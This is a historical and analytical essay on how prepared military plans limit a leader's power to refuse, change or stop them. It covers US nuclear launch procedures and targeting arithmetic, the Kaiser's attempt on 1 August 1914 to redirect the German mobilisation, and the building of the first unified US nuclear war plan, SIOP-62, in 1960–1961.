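# Preplanned Military Responses and Human Override, from the First Nuclear War Plans to AI

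## Nuclear war plans and the three ways a leader can override one

A military plan is a set of decisions that an armed force makes before it has to act. Staff officers choose the objectives, assign units to them and work out the sequence and timing of each movement, so that in a crisis one short order can set thousands of people in motion. The more completely a staff settles the details in advance, the harder it becomes for the leader who gives the order to ask for anything else. This difficulty is old, but nuclear weapons make it acute, because a leader may have only minutes to decide and cannot undo the result. Air-defence systems that fire by themselves and software that drafts plans for commanders create newer forms of the same difficulty.

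An override is the power of a responsible human to refuse, change or stop a prepared military response. Whether a leader has this power in practice depends on what the planners have built, so this section begins with what a plan contains.

### What a nuclear war plan contains

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-72* (2020), the American armed forces' common doctrine for nuclear operations, gives five reasons for planning nuclear attacks before a crisis. Planning gives officials something definite to discuss, helps them identify what intelligence they lack, lets them estimate how well an attack would succeed and what unintended harm it would do, and makes fast execution possible. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Operations* (2020) adds that prepared options keep control centralized while shortening response time.

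American planning starts with written guidance from the president on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn this into more detailed instructions, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in Nebraska that runs the nuclear forces, selects targets to match. Its planners then choose a weapon and an aim point for each target. They coordinate the attacks flight by flight, accounting for which missiles and aircraft are available, how long each takes to get ready, which countries it would fly over and when it would arrive. Timing matters because one nuclear explosion can weaken the effect of the next weapon, a problem that planners call fratricide.

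The measure of success is damage expectancy, the probability that a target suffers at least the required damage. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's nuclear handbook, gives the calculation in two steps:

- probability of arrival = reliability × survival before launch × penetration of defences
- damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage on arrival

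In an invented example, a missile has a 90 per cent chance of working, an 80 per cent chance of surviving until launch and a 90 per cent chance of getting past the defences, so it arrives about 65 per cent of the time. If an explosion at the aim point has a 90 per cent chance of doing the required damage, damage expectancy is about 58 per cent. A planner who needs 80 per cent must add a second weapon, which raises the figure to about 83 per cent if the two fail independently. One weapon may also cover several neighbouring targets, so changing one part of a plan can affect others. A leader who wants to spare one target may find that the weapon aimed at it also covers three others. Removing that weapon leaves gaps in their coverage, and someone has to recalculate the plan.

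For this reason, planners prepare the divisions beforehand. An option is an attack that the president can order separately from the rest of the plan, and a withhold is a set of targets or weapons that the president can leave out without redrawing the whole plan. The United States has had unified plans of this kind since SIOP-62, which President Eisenhower approved in 1960. Today the options are in a "black book" that a military aide carries near the president in a briefcase called the "football". STRATCOM revises them constantly. If Russia dismantles some missile silos, for example, planners remove those targets from the option that covers silos.

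### From warning to launch

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the fullest recent account of how an American nuclear launch would work. It draws on interviews with General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official. In this account, infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to STRATCOM, the North American air-defence command in Colorado and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars can pick up the missiles about ten minutes after launch. Officers compare the data from the two kinds of sensor, which work on different physical principles, and state how confident they are that an attack is under way. This is the first point at which a human can intervene, since the officers can judge the alarm false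 and stop the process.

If they think it may be real, they open an emergency conference and bring in increasingly senior people. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably connect the president immediately. Advisers can question the evidence and argue about the response, though some may be out of reach and the president can ignore the others. When the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the Pentagon command center convenes a formal decision conference.

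The president can then pick an option from the book, ask for something different or wait. No one else has to agree, and the Congressional Research Service notes that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. It says a missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive from Russia, and perhaps half that from a submarine near the coast. Analysts estimate that detection, conferences and transmission would leave the president less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

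To give the order, the president reads a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. The command center turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that release the missiles. Sending it takes about a minute.

Launch crews check the message against codes in their own safes. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each, and a crew "votes" for launch by turning its keys at the set time. Two votes are enough to launch all 50 missiles, even if the other three crews refuse. Land-based missiles could launch within about two minutes of the order reaching the crews, and submarine missiles after about fifteen.

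The officers along this chain seem to be a stronger check on an unprompted order than on one given under warning of attack. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that a president who rang the command center without any crisis in progress would meet questions first, and that whoever took the call would have a duty to ask for more information, "not say 'no'". Officers must also refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service judges that doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. An unprompted order leaves plenty of time for questions, whereas a warning of incoming missiles leaves almost none and also supplies the justification an officer would otherwise ask for. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate.

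### Refusing, changing and stopping

A leader can override a prepared response in three ways: refuse to start it, change it by substituting another response (such as one with fewer weapons or different targets), or stop it after it has begun. These three forms of override, and the four conditions that follow, are this reference's own categories for organizing the evidence. Official doctrine does not use them.

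A leader may be able to refuse a war plan but not change it or stop it once it has begun. In a hypothetical case, a small nuclear power has one war plan, which fires 40 missiles at 40 of its rival's bases. One morning a single missile from the rival destroys a remote radar station. The prime minister has full legal authority over the plan and can prevent any launch by refusing. She asks instead for a strike on one base, but her generals tell her that the missiles are programmed only for the full plan and that a new one would take nine hours. Believing that she must respond at once, she orders the full attack. Four minutes later the rival's leader calls to explain that a test missile went astray, but she has no way to recall the 40 missiles.

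American presidents have some power to change a plan at short notice. STRATCOM can use "adaptive planning" to build a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly. But Knight-Boyle reports that a crisis would not leave time to design a strike with hundreds of weapons for new objectives. Lawyers and planners in three offices also review each new option before it reaches the president.

A leader's power to stop an attack depends on the weapon. Bombers fly for hours, and their crews can receive orders on the way. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, describes the "positive control" system that Eisenhower approved in 1958. Bombers could take off on an alarm, circle at set points in the Arctic and wait there for an order to attack or go home. Once missiles have launched, no one can recall them or make them self-destruct (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2020).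 A July 1960 study for the National Security Council already questioned whether the United States should fire "irrecallable" missiles on a sensor report alone, a practice known as launch on warning, and stressed the need for alarms that would confirm actual missile hits. Only the president can rescind a launch order, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), but doing so can hold back only the missiles that have not yet left their silos or submarines.

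This limit is a choice, because missiles can be built to be destroyed in flight. Test missiles carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio. Frankel's *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) proposed a similar system for armed missiles, with satellites relaying a secret code that would destroy a warhead in flight. Frankel pointed out that a 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union obliged each side to make "every effort" to destroy or render harmless a weapon that it had launched by accident. The standing objection is that an enemy might get the code. General Thomas Power, an early head of the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, said that such a device would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapons. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* takes his remark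 from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. Frankel answered that an enemy with a hundred guesses at a 32-bit code would have far less than one chance in a million, and that several centres could each hold part of it, but he granted that nothing reduces the risk of espionage to zero. The disagreement is mainly about how much risk to the deterrent a government should accept for the chance to undo a mistaken launch.

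### Four conditions for a usable override

Legal authority is not enough for any of this. An override is usable when four conditions hold together.

1. **Someone has prepared an alternative.** A president's instruction does not guarantee it. Presidents Carter and Reagan issued guidance that called for limited strikes and for sparing cities, but the target planners in Nebraska worked without civilian scrutiny and drew up plans that did not reflect it, as Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, recounts.
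2. **The leader knows of it.** John F. Kennedy received his briefing on the emergency briefcase the day before he took office. Carter later complained that the book of options was too dense to use at speed, and officials cut it down to something that a former military aide compared to a diner's breakfast menu.
3. **There is time to choose it.** The estimate of under ten minutes covers understanding the warning as well as weighing the options.
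4. **The forces can carry it out.** Missile crews aim their weapons by entering the number of a strike plan. An attack that has no number yet is presumably one they cannot perform until planners build it and send it to them.

Meeting one condition can leave the others unchanged or make them harder to meet. In September 2026 Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of war, told the Senate that the Pentagon was increasing the nuclear options available to the president, according to testimony published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026). More options help meet the first condition, but they don't give the president more time to decide, and a longer list takes longer to read.

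Planners have to prepare for refusal, as they do for the other forms of override. A president can always do nothing, but one who believes that missiles are on the way will find it hard to wait unless enough weapons would survive to retaliate later. Submarines at sea provide that assurance, and bombers can leave their bases early, which is why the Congressional Research Service counts delay among the president's real choices. Land-based missiles add pressure to launch, because their silos are in known locations and an attack could destroy them.

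### Always and never

Governments have two requirements for nuclear weapons that are hard to meet together. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* says that a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and never in any other circumstances. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never" dilemma. As War on the Rocks explains, deterrence seems to require certain retaliation even after a surprise attack, while political control requires that no accident or rogue officer can cause a launch. Measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. Spare command aircraft and a rule that only two of five crews are needed make a launch more certain, while locks, codes and the rule that no one may have access to a weapon alone make an unauthorized launch less likely.

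The "never" side has exact standards. Before a weapon receives its arming signals, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a serious accident such as a plane crash. One of the signals that unlock the firing circuit indicates human intent, and a person has to enter it because designers may not store it in the weapon.

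None of these safeguards protects against a valid order based on a mistake. The "never" measures prevent only unauthorized use, and a president who misreads a false alarm is still authorized to order a launch. The "always" measures then help carry out that order. The meaning of "positive control" has also shifted toward ensuring that orders are carried out. In 1958 it meant that bombers could wait and turn back, but Air Force Global Strike Command now uses it to mean the ability to launch land-based missiles whenever the president orders it, whatever the obstacles.

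### Rigid plans and automated ones

A plan can escape human control in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the first, the plan is rigid and people carry it out as written. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that subordinate nuclear commanders "have very little flexibility" in adjusting a nuclear plan, whereas commanders in other operations expect to adapt as events unfold. People are still involved in every step before launch, and each of them can notice that something is wrong, but they usually have no other plan to follow.

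In an automated response, a machine carries out the script once its conditions are met, without anyone having to agree at that moment. The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. People can intervene only when they design the system, switch it on or interrupt it, and interrupting it requires someone who is watching, understands what the machine is doing and can reach the switch in time. Preparing more options can make a rigid plan more flexible, but it doesn't help an operator who has four seconds to cancel an automatic shot.

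Real systems combine rigid and automatic stages. An American missile launch is rigid until the crew turns the keys and automatic afterwards. In many warheads, the last lock opens when the weapon's sensors detect the expected flight path.

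## The German war plan of August 1914

On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany made the best-known attempt to change a rigid plan at the last moment. People carried out every step of the German plan, and the Kaiser had authority over all of them. Yet within an evening he accepted his chief of staff's word that he could not have the war he wanted.

Five weeks before Germany mobilised, a Bosnian Serb had assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary set out to punish Serbia with German support, and Russia, an ally of France, took Serbia's side. On 30 July Russia ordered general mobilisation, calling up its reservists and preparing the whole army for war. The Kaiser gave the German order at five in the afternoon on 1 August. In two sentences, published by German History in Documents and Images as *The Kaiser’s Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, he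 told the army and navy to make ready "in accordance with the mobilization plans" and set 2 August as the first day. He did not have to say which plan, since the army had only one for a war of this kind.

### The exchange at the palace

Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, was on his way back to his office when the Kaiser recalled him. Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, had telegraphed that the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was offering to keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack it. The Kaiser was overjoyed. "We simply march the whole of our army to the east!" he told Moltke (HistoryNet's translation).

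Moltke answered that it could not be done, because nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men. He said the arrangements had taken a year to work out and could not be changed once settled. If the Kaiser insisted, he would have "a disorganized mob of armed men with no arrangements for supply". The Kaiser retorted that Moltke's uncle, who had led the Prussian army to victory over Austria and France, would have given him a different answer.

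Moltke also objected on strategic grounds, because France was already mobilising and an army that marched into Russia would leave a mobilised enemy behind it. By his own account, this argument did not persuade the Kaiser. The Kaiser gave way only when Moltke insisted that any change to the deployment would cause disastrous confusion and that he could not take responsibility for it. Moltke added that once the deployment was complete, he could move as many troops to the east as the Kaiser liked. According to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare, the Kaiser then telegraphed King George V that for technical reasons the mobilisation had to go ahead on both fronts.

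The Kaiser did stop one part of the plan for a few hours. On the first day of mobilisation the 16th Division was due to occupy Luxembourg, whose railways the army needed. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, objected that this would threaten France and make the British offer worthless. Without consulting Moltke, the Kaiser had an aide telegraph the division at Trier to stay out. When Moltke protested, the Kaiser told him to use other railways. Moltke went home in tears and refused to sign the written confirmation of the order. At eleven that night the Kaiser called him back and showed him a telegram from George V, who knew nothing of any British guarantee. Lichnowsky had misunderstood Grey. The Kaiser told Moltke that he could now do as he liked, and Moltke sent the division into Luxembourg.

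Most of these details come from an account Moltke wrote in November 1914, after the Kaiser had removed him from command. He was ill, worked without notes, and intended the account only for his wife. He had reason to defend his conduct, but if he had cared only about his reputation, he would probably have left out his tears. He was convinced that the Kaiser would never have signed the mobilisation order if Lichnowsky's telegram had arrived half an hour earlier. If he was right, the Kaiser could still have refused the plan that afternoon, but it was already too late to get a different one.

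### One timetable

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Russia would take longer to mobilise, so the General Staff planned to throw most of the army against France, defeat it quickly and then turn east. Historians usually call this the Schlieffen Plan, after Moltke's predecessor as chief of the General Staff, though the staff kept revising it and Moltke made important changes.

The deployment depended on trains. Reservists joined their units, the units collected horses and equipment, and trains carried them to the frontier in a fixed order. Moltke wrote that every train ran to the minute, so any change was bound to have serious effects. Trains share track, locomotives and unloading platforms. A division that went east instead of west would take up capacity planned for other units, and its food and ammunition would still be travelling to the French border. The network was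 so large that the staff's railway section was still drawing up a new timetable, with about 3,000 routes, when the war interrupted the work.

The staff had once kept a second plan, for sending the main force against Russia, which it revised every year until abandoning it in April 1913. According to HistoryNet, Moltke did not tell the Kaiser that such a plan had ever existed. Moltke probably let it lapse partly because of his view of French policy. The Foreign Office had suggested to him in earlier years that France might stay neutral in a war between Germany and Russia. He thought this so unlikely that he advised declaring war on France at once if its attitude was in doubt. Since the staff did not expect to fight Russia alone, it had little reason to keep a timetable for doing so, and without one the Kaiser had fewer options in August 1914.

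Another of Moltke's decisions left less time for diplomacy. Schlieffen had planned to march through the southern Netherlands. Moltke wanted to keep the Dutch neutral, partly so that Germany could keep trading through their ports, so his right wing had to pass through the narrow gap between Aachen and the Dutch border. The Belgian fortress of Liège stood in the way. He planned to take it by surprise on 5 August, before anyone could destroy the railway line there. According to 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia of the war, the raid put the army under great time pressure and "left no room for political solutions".

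### Could the trains have gone east?

Moltke died in 1916. His notes, published later, angered Hermann von Staabs ("Staab" in many English accounts), a general who had once run the railway section and took Moltke's answer as an insult to its work. In 1925 Staabs published a book of tables and charts to show that the section could have done what the Kaiser asked. According to the American historian Barbara Tuchman's summary in *The Guns of August* (1962), Staabs argued that, with notice on 1 August, he could have moved four of the seven western armies to the east by 15 August and left three to defend against France. Tuchman accepted that the plan could have been altered.

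Staabs knew the system well, but perhaps not as it stood in 1914. Weapons and Warfare describes him as the head of the railway division, but *Peebles Profiles Episode 173 Hermann von Staabs* says he became its chief in about 1903 and left in October 1908 to command a regiment. By the outbreak of war he commanded an infantry division. WEHD's *Wilhelm Groener* records that Groener was in charge of the field railways during the mobilisation. Staabs also wrote at a time when blaming Moltke was popular. Zuber's *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* describes how retired officers, including Groener, argued from 1920 onwards that Schlieffen had left an almost infallible plan and that Moltke had failed to understand it.

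A more serious difficulty is that the tables deal with moving the armies, while Moltke's warning was largely about supplying them. Even under the prepared plan, the armies of the right wing were fighting about 100 kilometres from their nearest railhead by the Battle of the Marne in September, and were running badly short of ammunition. An improvised campaign in Russia would hardly have been better supplied. A retired general also worked out the tables at leisure, so they do not prove that his successors could have produced them overnight.

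Still, Moltke had told the Kaiser that the change was impossible, and his own concession suggests that it was only slow and risky. The German reply to London offered a middle course, in which the armies would finish deploying on the French frontier and then stay there, provided that France stayed out of the war under British supervision. This did not require any train to change direction. The obstacle was the fighting planned for the first few days, in Luxembourg and at Liège, and the Kaiser had just shown that he could halt the Luxembourg part by telegram. Staabs's claim may have been too strong, but the Kaiser had more options on 1 August than Moltke told him.

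### War by timetable

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, Derrick's talk at the British National Archives, takes that sentence as its starting point. Tuchman gave a similar account, in which the heads of state tried to back away at the last moment but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". On this view, no general staff dared to let a rival start its trains first, and once one country mobilised, the diplomats ran out of time.

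The historian Marc Trachtenberg disputes this thesis in a forum on the origins of the war, *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). He suspects that it has lasted because it relieves political leaders of blame. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided on preparations that would allow it to mobilise faster later. It tried to keep them secret, and Trachtenberg infers that it knew they might provoke Germany. The Russians understood that Germany counted on mobilising first and could not let their preparations go unanswered. German leaders were equally aware of the danger. In a memorandum to Bethmann on 29 July, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke pressed for mobilisation against Russia and accepted that it would probably bring in France.

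Trachtenberg also questions the idea that military schedules cut short a settlement that was already near. Until late July the German government thought that Russia was bluffing. Bethmann changed course only after he learned, on 29 July, that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary. At three the next morning he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. Trachtenberg accepts as "largely correct" the argument that Russia's general mobilisation then ended the talks before they could succeed, but he argues that there would have been no talks without the earlier military moves. He describes the crisis as a "competition in risk taking", a phrase from Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy. In such a competition, preparing for war shows resolve because it is dangerous.

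Dale Copeland, replying to him in the same forum, puts far more of the blame on Germany. He argues that its leaders preferred a continental war while they could still win one, and that the long dispute over who mobilised first is a distraction. Still, both men explain the war mainly by what governments wanted and were prepared to risk.

Russian leaders seem to have believed that Germany, like Russia, could mobilise and then wait, according to Mental Floss' popular history *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*. They did not know that the first German troops were due to cross a border within hours. Van Evera (1984), a political scientist, blames the tight schedules on a "cult of the offensive", a growing belief among Europeans that attackers would win short, decisive wars, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways were making defence stronger. If he is right, the timetables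 left no slack because generals expected the side that attacked first to win.

Trachtenberg's criticism seems right about the decision to go to war. It matters less for the evening of 1 August, when the Kaiser had already accepted war with Russia and was trying to avoid one with France. At that point the lack of an eastern timetable did narrow his options.

### The comparison with nuclear war

John F. Kennedy read Tuchman's *The Guns of August* the year it came out. That October, American intelligence discovered a Soviet missile site in Cuba, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff unanimously recommended an attack. The book was one reason for Kennedy's wariness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *100 years after World War I, what have we learned?* (2014). He told his brother Robert that he would not follow a course that allowed anyone to write a similar book called *The Missiles of October*, as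 the Library of America (2012) recounts. He also gave a copy of Tuchman's book to the British prime minister and wanted every naval officer to have one, according to the Jewish Chronicle's *She helped JFK avoid nuclear war*, which adds that historians have long since rejected her thesis.

The anecdotes deserve some caution. Morgan (2023) points out in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* that Kennedy's circle dominated the early writing on the crisis and presented it as a triumph of his judgment. Later research gives more weight to miscalculation, last-minute compromise and luck.

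Writers on nuclear weapons have drawn conflicting lessons from 1914. Taylor wrote in *War by Time-Table* (1969) that "the deterrent failed to deter", and he invited readers to find a moral for their own time. Schelling thought that the shared danger of war made governments compromise. Paul Bracken, a student of nuclear command, later compared nuclear alerts with the mobilisations of 1914. In *War by train timetable*, Ham likens dispatching the first train to pressing the nuclear button.

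Ham's comparison is weak on the points that matter most for an override. He accepts that stopping the trains was hard but technically possible, whereas a missile in flight cannot be recalled. Governments in 1914 also had days rather than minutes to respond to one another's preparations. The comparison holds better for the pressure to go first. The German plan lost value with every day that Russia mobilised, and Germany had no equivalent of nuclear-armed submarines at sea to make waiting safer.

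The closest parallel with SIOP-62 is the leaders' dependence on their officers for information, and it has little to do with speed. The Kaiser had several hours between Lichnowsky's telegram and the one from George V, but he did not use them to test what Moltke had told him. The Globalist blames him for never asking for a second opinion, and argues that civilians can control the machinery of war if they press hard enough for alternatives. The criticism is fair, but it is hard to see whom he could have asked. Moltke recalled that he stood completely alone in a room with the Kaiser, the chancellor and the war minister. He still won the argument, because none of them knew enough about the railways to contradict him. Groener did, but he was on Moltke's own staff, and Staabs's tables did not appear until eleven years later. In 1961 the American civilians who wanted to change SIOP-62 also had to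 get their answers from the officers who resisted the change.

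## How the first unified American nuclear war plan was built, 1960–1961

SIOP-62 was the first American plan to combine the nuclear weapons of the Air Force, Navy and Army in a single attack. The historian David Rosenberg called it "an American Schlieffen Plan" and thought it a technical triumph with even less basis in political and military reality than the German plan (Burr, *The Creation of SIOP-62*, 2018). Rosenberg was one of two researchers who took notes from the Navy's files on the plan in 1981, before the Navy reclassified them. The government has since released enough to show how the plan worked and why the officers responsible for it resisted dividing it.

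### Why Eisenhower wanted a single plan

By the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command (SAC) was no longer the only force that could drop a hydrogen bomb on the Soviet Union. Fighter-bombers could carry megaton weapons, and the commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific had their own aircraft and targets. An analysis in March 1960 showed that SAC planned to strike about half of the scheduled targets and the other commanders the rest. Commanders often wanted the same targets. These details come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of the briefing that their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, gave President Kennedy on 13 September 1961. The political scientist Scott Sagan persuaded the government to declassify most of it and published it in 1987.

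The Joint Chiefs had tried to coordinate the strikes through worldwide conferences and centres in England and Hawaii, but were not satisfied with the results. The Navy's new Polaris submarines were about to add another set of missiles. In August 1959 the chairman, General Nathan Twining, asked the service chiefs eighteen questions, including whether the country needed one integrated plan and who should write it. The chiefs deadlocked, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history credits Twining with helping to resolve the deadlock.

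A staff under Lieutenant General Hickey compared retaliation against military targets, against cities and industry, and against a mixture of the two. Its report, Study 2009, favoured the mixture, and Eisenhower approved that choice in February 1960. His decision made destroying Soviet forces and Soviet cities a single task. Lemnitzer cited it to Kennedy as a reason the plan had to be carried out as a whole.

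In August 1960 Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, proposed that the head of SAC, General Thomas Power, should also direct target planning for all the services. The draft directive enclosed in *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster* argued that a single plan would make the forces support one another and avoid wasted effort. It added that the Joint Chiefs' own staff lacked the people and equipment to write one.

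Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, took his objections to Eisenhower. By his account, the Office of the Historian's *Draft Memorandum for the Record*, the president insisted "over and over again" on a single plan that people had to follow. Eisenhower thought who wrote it was a procedural question, and he wanted it to cover only the first strike, which he took to mean the first 24 hours. Burke agreed that there should be one plan but opposed a "fixed rigid plan made by one commander for the forces of another commander". He warned that if the Joint Chiefs could not write the plan themselves, they would have great difficulty checking it. Eisenhower let Power go ahead, but put off a final decision until the chiefs and the services had analysed and corrected the result.

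### Four months in Nebraska

Power's new organisation, the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, worked at SAC headquarters and grew to about 300 people. It began with the Bombing Encyclopedia, a catalogue of more than 80,000 possible targets, and cut it to the 3,729 installations it considered essential to attack. The planners grouped neighbouring installations into "target islands" and chose aim points where one explosion could destroy several. This left 1,060 aim points.

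The planners scored the targets to rank them. SAC already had one scale for military targets and another for cities and industry, but the two were mathematically incompatible, so the staff invented a third. Burke called it "an arbitrary judgment" in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*.

The planners then assigned weapons in the order they would arrive: ballistic missiles, aircraft from bases near the Soviet Union, and finally forces from the United States. They added weapons to each aim point until the chance of getting at least one through reached the required level. They allowed for bad weather and darkness, since more than a fifth of the force could not operate reliably in either. Last, they wrote a timing sheet for every bomber and missile so that the weapons would not destroy one another. Burr (2007) suggests in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* that the SIOP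 was essentially a stack of these sheets.

Eisenhower asked his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to examine the method, and the staff briefed him and two colleagues on 3–5 November 1960. In his report, *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, he found that the planners were following their orders and called their work "the best that could be expected under the circumstances". Although he has a reputation as a critic of the plan, he advised the president to put it into effect.

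But he did not accept that objective calculation had produced the plan. So many steps depended on judgment that the scores and computer runs seemed to him "of very secondary importance". The staff had done two important parts of the work by calculation and then redone them by judgment. He also saw that the plan was largely a refinement of SAC's earlier ones.

The government still withholds several of Kistiakowsky's reasons for wanting changes, but Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) gives some of them. He thought that the cautious way of estimating damage might lead to overkill, far more destruction than the purpose required. He also questioned sending in the slower forces when the first wave alone would do such "extensive" damage. He feared worse effects later if planners used the same methods for the smaller force that might survive a surprise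 attack, because they could assign those weapons badly and then treat the poor result as "evidence" that the country needed more. Eisenhower reportedly said that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me".

Gates, the Joint Chiefs and the senior commanders met in Omaha on 1 and 2 December. The careful check that Eisenhower had promised Burke did not happen. Burke told his admirals that those present had approved the plan based on Power's presentation, "without study of SIOP by conferees", and that the target list was not available. Gates and the naval officers had asked nearly all the questions. Burke still thought the approval was justified, because naval officers had worked on the plan and every commander considered it better than the previous ones. The plan took effect in April 1961.

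### The attack

The planners divided the weapons between an alert force, which crews kept ready to launch on about fifteen minutes' warning, and a follow-on force, which needed hours of preparation. After a surprise attack, the United States would have had little more than the alert force. The country could launch both forces only if it had longer warning, and it might then strike first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming.

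*U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (Unredacted, 2011) describes estimates of the plan's death toll that the Joint Chiefs prepared for the White House in June 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Fred Kaplan, the other researcher who saw the Navy's files in 1981, found a higher total in those files.

| | Alert force | Full force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers, missiles and other delivery systems | 1,004 | 2,244 | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
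| Weapons | 1,685 | 3,267 | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Aim points | 725 | 1,060 | Burr |
| Cities attacked | 199 | 295 | Unredacted |
| Explosive power in megatons | 2,164 | 7,847 | Burr |
| Expected Soviet deaths | 80 million | 108 million | Unredacted |
| Expected Soviet and Chinese deaths (Kaplan) | 175 million | 285 million | Burr |

The documents disagree on some details. A Navy message from April 1961 gives the alert force 1,706 weapons, and the planning staff's history counts 1,043 aim points, of which 706 were in the Soviet Union. The June report puts Soviet deaths from the full attack at 54 per cent of 217 million people, or about 117 million rather than 108 million. All the estimates are probably too low, because the planners concentrated on blast and took little account of the resulting fires.

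The remaining 337 aim points in the staff's count were in China, Eastern Europe and other communist countries. The Joint Chiefs expected the full attack to kill about 104 million people in China and 2.6 million in Poland, where the Soviet Union had air defences. According to the Nautilus Institute (2015), the plan called for launching every strategic nuclear weapon as soon as a nuclear war with the Soviet Union began. The United States could therefore have attacked China even if China had no part in the war. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves as Well as Our Enemy"* (2004) reports that General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected that the plan provided for the "attack of a single list of Sino-Soviet countries" without distinguishing those at war with the United States from those at peace with it. Shoup had also been Burke's only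 ally against giving the work to SAC, according to a conversation between Burke and the Navy secretary that the Archive has published.

Despite its size, the attack would not have disarmed the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs estimated in June 1961 that even if the United States struck first, it would severely damage only 42 per cent of Soviet long-range nuclear forces. Each listed target had a high probability of being destroyed, but the list could not include weapons that American intelligence had not found.

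### Fourteen options with one purpose

SIOP-62 had fourteen numbered options, according to the briefing, and they differed mainly in how long the president would wait before launching. The Strategic Air Command history describes an option in this plan as "a factor of time". Option 1 launched the alert force immediately. An hour of preparation made another 95 delivery systems ready, and by Option 7, after six hours, 1,658 were ready. Option 14 needed at least fourteen hours and launched everything. The planning staff's history lists sixteen options, the last after 28 hours, but they worked the same way.

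With more time, the plan sent more weapons against the targets assigned to the alert force and then added less important targets. No numbered option had a different aim, such as destroying Soviet missiles while sparing cities. The plan did, however, give ballistic missiles different targets for retaliation and for striking first.

The president could also withhold attacks on any of the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies, but not on the air defences there. To spare a country completely, he had to tell commanders early enough for them to change their plans. Withholding only the other attacks would probably have done little to protect Poland, where the air defences were a main reason for the attack.

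Lemnitzer told Kennedy that the president could also order commanders to spare any category of target in any area, including cities, because they kept control of their forces. The Joint Chiefs had earlier assured Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, that they could exempt particular countries. In principle, then, Kennedy could have spared China. But Lemnitzer described such flexibility as "not included in the design of the plan", and warned that carrying out only part of the plan would mean accepting "certain grave risks".

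### The case against leaving anything out

The most concrete of those risks was to the bombers, which had to get past fighters, radars and anti-aircraft missiles to reach targets deep in the Soviet Union. The first weapons would destroy defences near the border. Later aircraft would then bomb the next defences and targets as they flew inland, clearing corridors for the aircraft behind them. The planners called this method "bomb as you go". If the president left some of those defences out of the attack, the aircraft that followed would have to face them.

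The forces also depended on one another's timing. The ground rules in Blouin and Ingelido's *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS* (1960) required every force to time its launch from a common moment, called E hour. Aircraft carried spare fuel so they could speed up or slow down before entering the target area and avoid other explosions. A bomber that left an hour late because someone wanted to reconsider its target might have flown into a nuclear blast on the way.

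A calculation with invented figures shows the effect on damage expectancy. Suppose a weapon has a 0.6 chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 0.8 chance of destroying its target. Its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so it fails with probability 0.52. If the weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* weapons destroys the target is 1 − 0.52ⁿ. Three weapons give 86 per cent and four give 93 per cent, so a planner who needs 90 per cent must send four.

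If the president withholds the strikes on air defences and the chance of arrival falls to 0.4, each weapon succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Five weapons then give an 85 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and six give just over 90 per cent. The planner needs two more weapons for every target behind those defences, but SIOP-62 had already committed the whole force.

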